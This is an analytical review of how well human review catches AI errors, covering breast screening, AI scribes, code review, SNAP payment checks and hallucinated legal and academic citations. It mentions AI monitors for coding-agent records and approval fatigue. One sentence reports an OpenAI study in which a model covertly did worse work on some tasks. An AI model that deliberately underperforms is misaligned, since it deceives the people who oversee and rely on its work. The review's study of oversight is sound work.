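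*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that screeners at one European airport caught 88% of the fake threats. But some were easy to recognise as fake. When 51 screeners rated a sample of 600 images, they judged 34% unrealistic because the object was badly placed or no attacker would hide it there. The share was 65% for objects added to loose items in a tray and 8% for objects added to a bag.

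Riz à Porta and colleagues did not test whether fake threats help screeners catch real ones, and a high score on fakes doesn't show that they do. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites a real-world miss rate as high as 95% among baggage screeners. That figure comes from a different test, so it isn't directly comparable with the score on fakes, but a large gap is possible when fakes are easier to spot than real threats.

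### Tested changes and recommendations

The best-supported change is to add a different kind of check, such as a program that applies fixed rules. There is good laboratory evidence for planting errors, but little from real work. Suppose the claims office did both, and planting errors raised the examiners' catch rate from 75% to 82.6%, the same gain as the students made. About 70 errors would then escape each month instead of 100. If a program caught 71% of those, as Ghafouri's did with planted clinical errors, about 20 would remain. That would be a large improvement, but still twice the managers' limit. This estimate assumes that results from letter searches and simulated hospital orders also hold for insurance claims.

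Several other changes are so far mainly recommendations. Shi and colleagues propose having people answer before they see the AI's advice, and testing this on confident AI mistakes in particular. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to organise a coding agent's record so that an AI monitor can point users to the decisions most worth checking. It helped most of the eight models tested find those decisions and the evidence for them. But the main experiments scored the monitors, not the people who would use them, and the Magentic-UI studies show that better-organised evidence doesn't always lead people to catch more errors.

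*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) recommends that AI companies plant flaws in their agents' work and measure how many get past both the AI monitors and the human reviewers. Testing the two together would reveal any blind spot they share, at least for the kinds of flaw the company plants. The paper also recommends measuring the time from an agent's action to the repair, because too many warnings could delay the response even if the monitors catch nearly everything.

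## Field trials and deployed systems: outcomes and costs

A short experiment can measure how many errors a reviewer catches, but organisations that use AI every day can also find out how much work the checking takes, which errors get through over the years, and whether reviewers keep their skills. The most encouraging results come from breast screening, where an AI helped decide how many people should look at each image.

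### Mammography with fewer readings

In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists usually read each woman's mammograms. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of a trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this double reading or to reading with AI support.

The AI gave each examination a score from 1 to 10. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, one radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The AI also helped the radiologists look for signs of cancer. About 90% of examinations went to a single reader, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, so 100 examinations needed about 110 readings instead of 200, or 45% fewer. *Augmentation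 or erosion?* reports a measured reduction of 44.3% in the interim results and 44.2% in the full trial.

Screening found 80.5% of cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the double-reading group. The rest were *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years. In both groups, 98.5% of women without cancer got a clear result, so the rate of false alarms didn't increase.

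The first pair of percentages may make the benefit look larger than it is. With AI, radiologists detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it. Interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000, from 1.76 to 1.55, which could be chance. They should have fallen by about 1.4 per 1,000 if all the extra cancers would otherwise have come to light within two years. Most of the extra cancers would therefore probably have stayed hidden for longer, and a few might never have caused trouble. Screening with AI did catch a larger share of invasive cancers, which is somewhat reassuring because these are more dangerous than cancers that have yet to spread into surrounding tissue. But the trial did not measure deaths or unnecessary diagnoses.

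The review was designed in stages, which is quite different from asking a person to approve an AI's draft. At least one radiologist read every examination, so the AI could not clear anyone alone. A low score meant only that there was no second reading, and human second readers add fairly little. The score was also a good guide to where a second reading would be useful. In a retrospective study of the same version of the AI, 87.1% of the cancers found at screening had a score of 10, compared with 45.0% of interval cancers, so the score is much less helpful for the cancers that screening tends to miss.

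The trial tested the scores and the help with detection together, so it can't show how much each contributed. Other programmes have also had good results. In Germany, a study of 463,094 women found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without, and slightly fewer women in the AI group had to return for tests. In Denmark, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 with AI, and reading work fell by a third. Neither comparison was randomised, so other differences may explain part of the gain.

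*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish trial in which the AI was an independent reader. The AI and one radiologist found slightly more cancers than two radiologists, and the AI alone found about as many as two radiologists. A consensus meeting still discussed the images that the AI flagged, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*.

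The breast screening results are strong evidence that AI with human review can beat current practice at a lower cost. They don't show that review can match near-perfect output, since the AI and the radiologists together still missed almost a fifth of the known cancers.

### Doctors checking AI notes

AI scribes listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note, which the doctor then corrects and signs. The evidence is much weaker for these systems, in which a person does approve the machine's text.

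*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-month pilot at the University of California, Davis, in 2024. Thirty-one volunteer doctors used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes and rated 356 of the drafts.

| Problem in the draft | Share of drafts |
|---|---|
| Left out something the doctor would have included | 18.0% |
| Invented something nobody discussed | 11.5% |
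| Misreported or misattributed something from the visit | 9.3% |
| Any error with a risk of serious harm if left uncorrected | 5.3% |

One draft wrongly stated that a patient had diabetes. Another included an instruction to start taking aspirin for ankle pain, which the doctor had not proposed, and a third left out a CT scan that the doctor had discussed. If the rated drafts were typical, about 400 of the 7,545 notes contained an error this serious before the doctor checked them.

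The true error rates could be higher, because the doctors judged drafts of their own consultations, usually a few hours later, and any error they missed wasn't counted. Newer scribes, though, may make fewer mistakes than the one the hospital tried in 2024.

Taylor and colleagues report that doctors typically changed 9% of the words in a draft and left 14.9% of drafts unedited, but they did not count how many errors the doctors corrected. Because 68% of the rated drafts had no problems, such light editing doesn't prove carelessness. But the average share of words changed ranged from 1.9% for one doctor to 69.3% for another, which is hard to explain by draft quality alone. Some of that variation must reflect how the doctors like their notes written, and some may reflect how carefully they read.

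Error rates for AI notes depend a lot on whether errors are counted per sentence or per note. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cites a study by Asgari and colleagues of 12,999 sentences in AI notes, of which 1.47% contained something invented. Of those inventions, 44% could have affected diagnosis or treatment. If a note has 20 sentences and the errors are independent, about a quarter of notes contain an invention, and about one in eight contains one that could affect diagnosis or treatment.

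The best available measure of how many errors review removes comes from speech recognition, an older technology. *For the record* reports that 63.6% of notes made with it had a clinically significant error before review and 7.8% afterwards. The result may not carry over to AI scribes, because a misheard word often produces a sentence that makes no sense, while text invented by an AI scribe reads fluently and its omissions leave nothing on the page to notice.

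A better AI scribe could leave out less. In simulated medication histories, *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* found that a scribe with a camera got 46 of 2,160 items wrong, only ten of them by omission. But it recorded one patient's prawn allergy as no known allergies, an error that a doctor could easily miss when reading the note alone.

Doctors do edit the substance of AI-drafted notes. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* analysed 200 consultations and found that the most common edits were to symptoms, prescriptions, and orders for tests and procedures, while few were about style. How thoroughly doctors check the notes is less clear. *Ambient AI in primary care* surveyed 141 British general practitioners who use AI scribes, and 44% said they find errors in 10% to 30% of their documentation. About 41% said they correct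 nearly all of their documentation, and 16% said they correct a tenth or less. These are the doctors' own estimates, and nobody checked the finished notes for errors they had missed.

A hospital could measure this with little effort. The doctors at Davis typically took 38 seconds to enter a rating. If a second person also compared a sample of signed notes with recordings of the visits, the hospital would learn how many errors remain after the doctor's review, as well as how many the drafts contain.

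### How review reduces the time saved

AI can save much less work than its speed suggests. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI study, compared AI models with experienced professionals on 220 tasks from 44 occupations. Professionals took 404 minutes on average to complete a task, while GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes. But experts took 109 minutes to assess a draft, and they preferred GPT-5's version to the professional's only 39% of the time.

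Suppose the expert reviews every draft and does the whole task by hand if the draft isn't good enough. The average time is M + R + (1 − w)H, where M is the model's time, R the review time, w the share of drafts that are good enough and H the time to do the task by hand. For GPT-5 that is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes, which makes the expert only 1.12 times faster. If the expert keeps asking for new drafts until one is good enough, the average is (M + R)/w, or 291 minutes, which makes the expert 1.39 times faster.

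| Model | Drafts preferred to the professional's | Speed gain, model time only | Gain with one try | Gain with repeated tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327 times | 0.87 times | 0.46 times |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161 times | 1.08 times | 1.28 times |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90 times | 1.12 times | 1.39 times |

Having the AI draft a task and a person review the draft takes about 28% as long as doing the task by hand, so trying the AI first saves time only if more than about 28% of its drafts are good enough to use. Trying GPT-4o first made the work slower than doing it by hand.

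Patwardhan and colleagues make one pessimistic assumption, that an expert who rejects a draft starts again from nothing. Other experts rated most of GPT-5's losing drafts as better than nothing, and their most common verdict was "acceptable but subpar". Lijo therefore puts the real gain from this way of working between 1.12 times, if experts start again after rejecting a draft, and 3.56 times, if repairing the draft takes no time.

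Newer models will be nearer the top of that range, but they can't go much beyond it while an expert reviews every draft. A model that was as fast as GPT-5 and good enough 80% of the time would make the expert 2.1 times faster, even if the expert redid the other 20% of the work from scratch. The claims office has a similar limit. Reviewing a claim there takes 12 minutes and settling one by hand takes 30, so no AI can make the examiners more than 2.5 times faster unless they check less or check faster.

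The figures are optimistic in another respect. They are calculated as if the expert never accepts a bad draft, and they leave out the cost of disasters. Experts rated about 3% of GPT-5's losing drafts as catastrophic, for instance because they gave a wrong diagnosis or recommended fraud.

People can also finish sooner by letting more errors through. Lijo re-examines an experiment in which Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave business consultants a task that GPT-4 handled badly. Consultants working without AI were right 84.5% of the time and took 37.7 minutes. Those with GPT-4 and an introduction to prompting took 26.2 minutes but were right only 60.0% of the time. Using GPT-4 this way saved 11.5 minutes per task but added about one wrong answer for every four tasks, so it was worthwhile only if someone could catch and undo a wrong answer in less than 47 minutes.

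*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies to patients. In hospitals that tried them, staff used few of the drafts and had to edit nearly all of those they used. Many felt the drafts lightened their work, but measurements of the time saved were inconsistent.

### Code review

Software teams usually have a second developer review each change, so AI that writes code faster can leave more work for reviewers. METR's early 2025 study is one of the few randomised trials to record any of that later work. In it, 16 experienced developers completed 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly assigned whether they could use AI on each task.

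In METR's trial, developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they used AI. Lijo reanalysed the data and found that they spent an average of 14.9 minutes fixing a change after review when they had used AI and 9.7 minutes when they had not. This difference could be due to chance. If it is real, reviewers sent back AI-assisted work more often, or the work they sent back was harder to fix.

The 19% figure is out of date. In METR's follow-up in late 2025, nine developers returning from the first trial completed tasks about 18% faster with AI, though METR warned that the choice of tasks and participants may have biased this result. The first trial still shows that a company shouldn't rely on its staff's impressions to decide whether review uses up the time AI saves. Developers in that trial were off by about 40 percentage points when they estimated how AI had affected their speed.

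Even a modest rise in output can cause long delays if reviewers are already busy. Suppose a senior developer can review 10 changes a day and receives eight, with both arrivals and review times varying at random. Standard queueing theory gives the average time from submission to approval as 1/(10 − 8), or half a day. If AI raises submissions by 19%, to 9.5 a day, the average time quadruples to 1/(10 − 9.5), or two days. The developer's easiest way to shorten the queue is to read each change less carefully.

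Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe a related problem called approval fatigue. Coding agents often ask permission before their next step, and users who keep approving these requests stop paying attention to them. Experienced developers also take shortcuts, such as assuming that code is correct if it passes its tests or that an agent will do what its plan says. This is a position paper that relies partly on developers' own accounts, so it doesn't show how common these habits are.

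### Choosing which cases to review

If reviewing everything takes too long, an organisation can have people review only the cases where the AI's confidence is lowest. The amount of review needed depends on how well low confidence predicts the AI's mistakes.

*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study by the company Scale AI, tested 16 AI systems on 750 questions about hospital records, such as whether an intensive-care patient had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system gave an answer and a confidence rating. The researchers used half of the cases to find the confidence level below which a person should take over, and the other half to test whether the system and its reviewers together would be right at least 76% of the time.

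| | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without review | 72.5% | 72.8% |
| Cases sent to a person | 29.6% | 39.2% |
| Errors among cases nobody reviewed (calculated) | 16% | 22% |
| Accuracy with review (estimated) | 85.6% | 82.8% |

The two systems were only 0.3 points apart in accuracy, but GPT-5.4 needed a third more human review to meet the same target. Its confidence ratings predicted its mistakes less well. Across all 16 systems, accuracy was almost unrelated to the quality of the confidence ratings. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five confidence levels, which left so few possible cutoffs for human review that people had to review every case.

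Both systems ended up well above 76% because the researchers aimed five points higher when they set the confidence level. Without that margin, fewer than half of the cut-offs they chose passed the test on new cases. An office that sets its cut-off on last year's claims without a margin can expect similar failures on new claims.

No doctor reviewed any cases in the study. Chatrath and colleagues instead assumed that reviewers would be right 90% of the time, which is generous compared with the results of experiments where people see an AI's answer first. For the system to pass, reviewers would have to be right at least 68% of the time with Sonnet 5 and 80.5% with GPT-5.4.

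A 76% target is also very low for high-stakes work. To reach 85%, people would have to review more than 90% of cases for every system. With either system in the table, at least one in six unchecked answers was wrong. Selective review works much better in breast screening, where the unselected cases still get one human reader and few contain a cancer.

### A simulation of food-assistance payments

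The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) helps low-income American households buy food. States decide which households qualify and how much each gets, and sometimes pay too much or too little. From October 2027, states whose payment errors come to 6% or more of the total will have to pay part of the cost of benefits, which could be hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Many states are therefore looking for errors before they pay, but they don't have enough staff to check every case thoroughly.

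*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) simulated three ways for SNAP agencies to use their existing staff. In the first, a statistical model ranks cases by risk, and reviewers search the riskiest ones first. In the second, an AI reads every file and flags specific discrepancies for reviewers to check, such as a wage that doesn't match the payslip. In the third, reviewers use both, checking flags in order of risk and then searching the riskiest cases that have no flags.

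The errors in the simulation are real ones, from government audits of cases in 2024, and mostly people made them. The AI is hypothetical. Its performance and that of the reviewers are assumptions:

| | Searching part of a risky case | Checking an AI flag |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer's time | 10 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Chance of correcting a real error | 50% | 80% |
| Errors within reach | any kind | only those visible in the file, of which the AI flags 80% |

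Chohlas-Wood also assumes that 80% of flags point to a real error. A reviewer would then correct 0.64 errors per flag, or one every eight minutes. If one in ten searches of a risky case covered a part with an error, a reviewer without flags would correct one error every 200 minutes. The flags save time mainly by sparing reviewers from searching files without errors.

Twenty-seven states and other jurisdictions started at or above 6%. The combined method brought 26 of them below 6%, compared with 25 for ranking by risk alone and 19 for using AI flags alone. Where both the combined method and risk ranking succeeded, risk ranking typically cost about seven times as much.

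The AI did badly by itself in places such as Massachusetts because it can't flag what isn't in the file. If an applicant never mentions a second job, for example, the documents are all consistent. Anyone who reads only the file would miss the error too, so the states would need other information, such as employers' records, to find it. When Chohlas-Wood changed the kinds of error the AI could detect, the number of jurisdictions it could bring below 6% without risk ranking varied from 14 to 27.

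The combined method remained cheaper in most jurisdictions under every alternative that Chohlas-Wood tried, but all of them kept some assumptions that favor it. They assume that reviewers' chances of success don't fall as the work becomes routine, and that one missed error doesn't make another more likely. The costs leave out building the AI and correcting the errors that reviewers find. No state has shown that an AI can flag these errors as well as it does in the simulation, so the sevenfold saving justifies a pilot but not yet staff cuts.

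Even if the assumptions hold, 6% is a lenient standard. It suits a programme in which most errors are in payments that the state can correct later, though a family that gets too little money for food may suffer before the correction.

### Loss of skill

All of these arrangements depend on people who can still do the work themselves, and reviewing may give them less practice at it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI helps while it is on. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a randomised trial of 685 patients in which doctors found at least one adenoma in 54.8% of patients with AI and 40.4% without it.

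According to *The Institutional Window*, a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues found that doctors working without AI detected adenomas in 28.4% of colonoscopies before their hospitals introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards. The doctors were experienced, each having performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. If the claims examiners' catch rate fell by the same proportion, from 75% to 59%, they would miss about 163 errors a month instead of 100.

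Critics have disputed that AI caused the decline, and the journal has published a correction to the paper. The study compared two periods without a control group, so a change in the patients, the doctors' workload or the choice of which procedures to do without AI could have produced the same result. *Augmentation or erosion?* treats the result as a warning sign from a single study that doesn't establish how large or lasting the effect is. The study also measured how well doctors work without AI, but a reviewer needs a different skill, noticing what the AI missed while it is running. Doctors could get worse at either skill without getting worse at the other.

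Mitchell and colleagues take the risk more seriously. They draw on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument that the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is to step in when it fails. They add that AI developers often train new systems on people's feedback, so the next system could learn to repeat errors that tired reviewers approved. Much of their evidence comes from other kinds of automation or from small early studies of AI, but their proposals are easy enough to try without waiting for better data. The proposals include rotating reviewers, adding deliberate pauses for thought, and setting aside some work for people to do without AI.

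The claims office could have its examiners settle 5% of claims, or 500 a month, by hand before they see the AI's answer. Each of these claims would take 30 minutes instead of 12, which would add 150 hours to the 2,000 that review takes now. These 500 independent checks would also show how often the AI is wrong. Nobody knows whether 5% is enough practice. *The Institutional Window* calculates that radiologists would need to do roughly nine cases in ten themselves. If the same were true of examiners, the work would take 4,700 hours, and the office would lose nearly all the time it hoped to save.

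## Cases where errors passed review, and how rules have responded

Research trials measure how often review fails, but they seldom show how a single error got past everyone who might have caught it. Court opinions and published corrections sometimes do, because someone had to work out what went wrong. Most well-documented cases involve invented citations, which are easy to prove false once someone checks them.

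### Invented cases in a murder appeal

Hannah Payne was sentenced in Georgia to life plus 13 years for murder and other crimes, and asked for a new trial. *Hannah Renee Payne v. The State*, the state supreme court's May 2026 opinion (available on FindLaw), describes how false citations got into the order denying her request.

1. The prosecutor used AI software to draft the state's brief against a new trial. Lawyers must check what they file, but she did not verify the citations.
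2. Payne's lawyers had good reason to look for weaknesses in that brief, but the false citations were still in use when the judge ruled.
3. The prosecutor also used AI to draft the judge's order. Law & Crime reports that the draft had 37 pages and that the order the judge issued in September 2025 had 33. Somebody had apparently revised the text, but false citations remained in it.
4. The state's brief to the supreme court, in December 2025, contained more of them. The prosecutor later withdrew nine of the authorities she had cited there.
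5. The justices finally noticed. At the hearing, according to Court TV's *Court that denied Hannah Payne new trial cited nonexistent cases*, the Chief Justice said the judge's order cited at least five cases that don't exist and at least five more that don't support the point made.

The prosecutor, who was under threat of punishment, then went back through her filings and listed 12 more cases that did not support her arguments. The court found that one of the 12 apparently doesn't exist, and that she had still missed at least one other.

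The trial judge's review was a primed check, since it started from a finished text by a lawyer who was supposed to have verified it. It was also hardly independent of the earlier steps, because the same person had prepared the brief and the draft order. Finding a case cited in both documents was therefore no evidence that it was real.

Georgia's judges had a warning less than 11 weeks before the judge in Payne's case issued the faulty order. In *Shahid v. Esaam* (Watkins, 2025), the state's court of appeals ruled on a divorce case in which the trial court's order relied on non-existent cases. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Georgia Trial Court Cites Likely AI-Hallucinated Cases (Possibly Borrowed from Party's Filing)* (2025), a lawyer had apparently drafted that order too, which is common in state courts.

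An automated check would have caught some of these errors. Since 2024, the Free Law Project, a US non-profit, has offered free software that compares every citation in a document with more than 18 million in its database and flags those it can't find. In *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, Hicks (2026) describes the kinds of mistakes this software would miss.

| Mistake | What catches it |
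|---|---|
| The case does not exist | An automatic look-up |
| The case exists but does not support the point | Reading the case |
| A later court overturned the case or set it aside | A citator, which tracks how later courts treated a case |
| The argument is weak or gives away too much | A lawyer who knows the client and the dispute |

The look-up would probably have flagged the five or more invented cases in the order but missed the misdescribed ones. However, a judge who learned that five citations were fake would have had good reason to read all the others, so a narrow check can lead reviewers to errors it doesn't flag itself.

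### Invented references in conference papers

Three to five experts reviewed each of the 5,290 papers that NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, accepted in 2025. GPTZero, a company that makes AI-detection software, then ran 4,841 of those papers through a program that searches for every reference, and its staff examined the references the program couldn't find. They identified 100 probable fabricated references in 53 papers, about 1% of those scanned.

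Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, sorted the 100 references by type and found that two thirds were complete inventions. One listed its authors as "John Smith and Jane Doe", and another began with "Firstname Lastname". Anyone who read those entries attentively should have been suspicious, so the reviewers probably did not read them. Adding reviewers does little good if the work is divided so that none of them thinks checking references is part of the job.

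Other fabricated references could pass a careless mechanical check. Four had a valid identifier that led to a real but different paper, so a reviewer who checked only that the link worked would have missed the error. Another 27 mixed real details with false ones, such as the right authors with the wrong title. One fake reference had also appeared in an early version of another paper, so a web search might have made it look real. A useful checking program has to compare the title, authors and date with the actual publication.

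The 1% figure may be too low. *Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026), cited in *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026), found at least two likely fabricated references in about one in 20 papers accepted at NeurIPS and a security conference in 2025. This count and the 1% figure cover different sets of papers, and both depend on how the researchers distinguish invented references from sloppy ones. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found nearly 300 affected papers at three language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025, half of them at the most recent conference.

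A false reference doesn't make a paper's results wrong, and the direct harm is usually small, but checking for false references is inexpensive. Fortune (2026) reports that ICLR, another large AI conference, has hired GPTZero to check submissions for fabricated citations during peer review.

### A consultants' report and two news stories

In October 2025, the consultancy Deloitte agreed to refund part of its fee for a report to Australia's employment department on automated penalties in the welfare system. Ansari puts the refund at 98,000 Australian dollars. The report cited academic works that don't exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte's staff had a chance to check the references before delivering the report, and so did the department before publishing it. According to press accounts at the time, an outside academic, Christopher Rudge, noticed the errors.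 The report credited a colleague of his with a book he had never heard of, on a subject outside her field.

Both organisations could have caught the invented works by searching a library catalogue, and the invented quotation by searching the judgment. In effect, they relied on a reader who happened to know the supposed author. Deloitte later disclosed that it had used an AI model on the report, but a client who doesn't know this from the start has little reason to look for the kind of mistake AI makes. Hale (2026), in *A major KPMG report on AI was found to be chock-full of*, describes AI hallucinations in a report by another large consultancy in June 2026.

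Newspapers have made similar mistakes. Tobitt (2026), in *AI in journalism*, reports that the New York Times published a quotation from the Canadian politician Pierre Poilievre that was an AI summary of his views, in words he had not used. An editor could have searched a recording or transcript for the exact words. Checking only whether the quotation matched his views might have missed the error, because the summary could have been accurate.

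Editors at the Mississippi Free Press, a non-profit news outlet, published an AI-written column under the name of an author who did not exist. They suspected nothing until an invoice arrived in a different name. Wired, a technology magazine, had discovered a fake freelance writer in the same way the year before. Comparing the two names exposed the problem, whereas checking citations would not have. The outlet could have asked for proof of identity before publishing the column rather than when paying for it.

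The fake columnist was also trying to deceive the editors. People who design review processes usually assume that errors are accidental, which may be wrong for AI too. *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (OpenAI, November 2026) reported that one of the company's models had covertly done worse work on some tasks.

### What the counts leave out

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about AI-invented material. He had found 2,334 by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). The quarterly count has fallen during 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin mainly credits better AI models and tools. The latest figures could still rise, because the quarter isn't over and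 he adds some decisions long after courts issue them.

Most of the decisions involve people who represented themselves. We can learn little about review from these cases, because they had no professional reviewer. But Hicks reports that more than 800 of the decisions involve licensed lawyers.

The database also can't show how often AI-assisted filings contain fake citations, because nobody knows how many AI-assisted documents people file. The 2026 figures add up to 1,390 decisions, which would be 1.4% of 100,000 AI-assisted documents filed in the same period, or 0.014% of 10 million. Charlotin's impression is that there are not "that many cases, all things considered".

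Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* database covers only decisions that discuss fake citations, not the wider set of fake citations. It omits those that lawyers find and delete before filing, where review worked, and those that nobody notices, where review failed completely. Every entry is an error that got past at least one person and that somebody else later caught. If judges start checking more carefully, the count will rise even if lawyers make fewer mistakes.

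*100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) is a smaller British collection with the same limits. Lee knew of two or three cases in February 2025 and had 100 entries by October 2026. Lee warns that some entries are only suspected or disputed, and that they don't show how often different groups make errors.

The record also over-represents errors that are easy to prove. A court can establish in minutes that a case doesn't exist, but whether a real case supports an argument may be debatable. Hicks cites tests of AI-written briefs in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points needlessly, dropped good arguments or relied on decisions that courts had set aside. If new models invent fewer cases but still make these mistakes, the number of recorded errors will fall faster than the harm from AI errors overall.

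Error rates are easier to estimate for scientific papers, because researchers can check all the references in a large collection, including those nobody complained about. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 of the references from 2025 were hallucinated. The 111 million include other years, so the rate for 2025 must be higher than one in 760. The audit also found that preprint sites and journals catch only a fraction of these errors. It doesn't count the fake references that authors removed before submitting their papers, so it doesn't measure how well authors check.

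### Punishing the person who signs

Courts have mainly held the person who signs a document responsible for its contents, whatever software helped write it. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the first famous case, a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in 2023 for filing decisions that ChatGPT had invented. The Georgia court suspended the prosecutor in Payne's case from practising before it for six months and required 12 extra hours of training.

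Most penalties are milder. In October 2026, Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, counted 587 American entries in Charlotin's database that involved lawyers. Of these, 116 recorded a professional sanction. The median payment was $3,000, and the largest was about $110,000. Several courts have said they would have been more lenient if the lawyer had admitted the mistake promptly.

Sanctions give reviewers a reason to check when they might otherwise bear little of the harm an error causes. But a fine justifies some checks much more easily than others. Suppose a brief has 20 citations and a lawyer's time is worth $300 an hour. A ten-minute automatic look-up costs $50, so a possible $3,000 fine justifies the look-up if it lowers the chance of being fined by more than 1.7 percentage points. Reading all 20 cases at 15 minutes each costs $1,500, which the fine alone would justify only if the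 reading lowered that chance by at least 50 points. Lawyers also care about their reputation, licence and clients, so they have more reason to read the cases than the fine gives them. Still, lawyers will mostly check for invented cases if those are mostly what courts punish.

*Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa) describes a lawyer who headed the subcommittee on AI at his firm, which had written rules for using the technology and had given training to over 200 of its staff. When the lawyer learned that quotations in his filing did not exist, he deleted the quotation marks but did not correct his misleading description of the decisions. The decisions were real, so checking that they existed would not have caught the problem. The court ordered him to pay $2,500 and did not penalize the firm.

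Judges disagree about how far responsibility should extend beyond the person who made the mistake. In Payne's case, the majority also admonished the district attorney's office. Two justices dissented because they thought the head of an office must be able to rely on her staff. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* describes a Delaware case in which a magistrate judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules but fined only two of them. The third had received the brief at the last minute but still took responsibility for its errors. Sparing him may be fair, but a second signature adds little protection if the signer has no time to read the document.

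Some responses also change the procedure. The Georgia court told the trial judge to issue a new order that neither side's lawyers had prepared, which should make the judge's review more independent. It also urged other trial judges to read draft orders carefully, but set no penalty for those who don't. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions a new American court rule that requires verification that the authorities cited in filings "exist and are accurately cited". A program can check that an authority exists, but somebody still has to read it to check that it is cited accurately.

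### Oversight and accuracy in European law

The European Union's AI Act requires both accurate AI and good human review for high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, lending and policing.

Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, notice when something goes wrong, and override or stop them. It specifically mentions automation bias as something those people must stay aware of. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border control.

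Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which providers must state in the instructions for use. It sets no general maximum error rate, and Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. Aviation guidance, by contrast, sets a numerical limit on how often a critical system may fail. A flexible standard makes sense for a law that covers so many kinds of system, but under it a company could provide a well-designed screen, a trained reviewer and a stop button without anyone knowing how many errors the reviewer misses. Staff could also ignore the rule that two people must confirm a match, as nurses at the Sydney hospital mostly ignored the policy on independent double-checks.

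Companies don't have to meet these requirements yet. An amendment postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for some systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). So there is no record yet of how well the two articles work together.

Naito argues that rules like Article 14 are written on the assumption that reviewers have enough time. Courts, patent offices and journals can't easily control how much material people send them, and AI makes it easier to send more. If AI triples the number of applications while better screening halves the error rate, harmful approvals still rise by half. If the reviewing work grows by 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers is enough for only 2.6 years. Naito would cap the amount that enters review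 and make people wait if they want to submit more. The argument is theoretical and the growth rates are assumptions, and Naito accepts that waiting has ethical drawbacks. The argument applies less to an organisation that controls its own caseload, such as a hospital with a fixed medical staff.

### Whether oversight cancels the savings

Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, make a more basic objection, using the police as their example. They accept that people can oversee an AI built for one task, such as estimating how likely someone is to reoffend. The system produces a score with a known error rate, and an officer adds information it doesn't have. General-purpose AI instead produces the whole analysis the officer would have written. To find a mistake in it, the officer must either know the right analysis already, in which case the AI isn't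 needed, or work it out, which means repeating the AI's work. They conclude that the promised automation is "achievable only to the extent that human oversight is relaxed".

They also doubt that police can solve the problem by keeping AI to low-stakes work. An AI summary of an incident may look like routine paperwork, but a supervisor might later use it to decide whether a child is at risk. They therefore want police forces to pause operational use of general-purpose AI until there are tested ways to evaluate it for specific police tasks.

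Checking an answer can take far less work than finding it. A lawyer may need hours to find a useful precedent, but if an AI finds one, the lawyer can confirm that it exists in seconds and read whether it supports the argument in perhaps 15 minutes. In OpenAI's comparison of AI and professional work, assessing a draft took about a quarter as long as doing the task. If an AI links each statement in a police report to a line in a witness interview, an officer can check those statements without writing the report from scratch.

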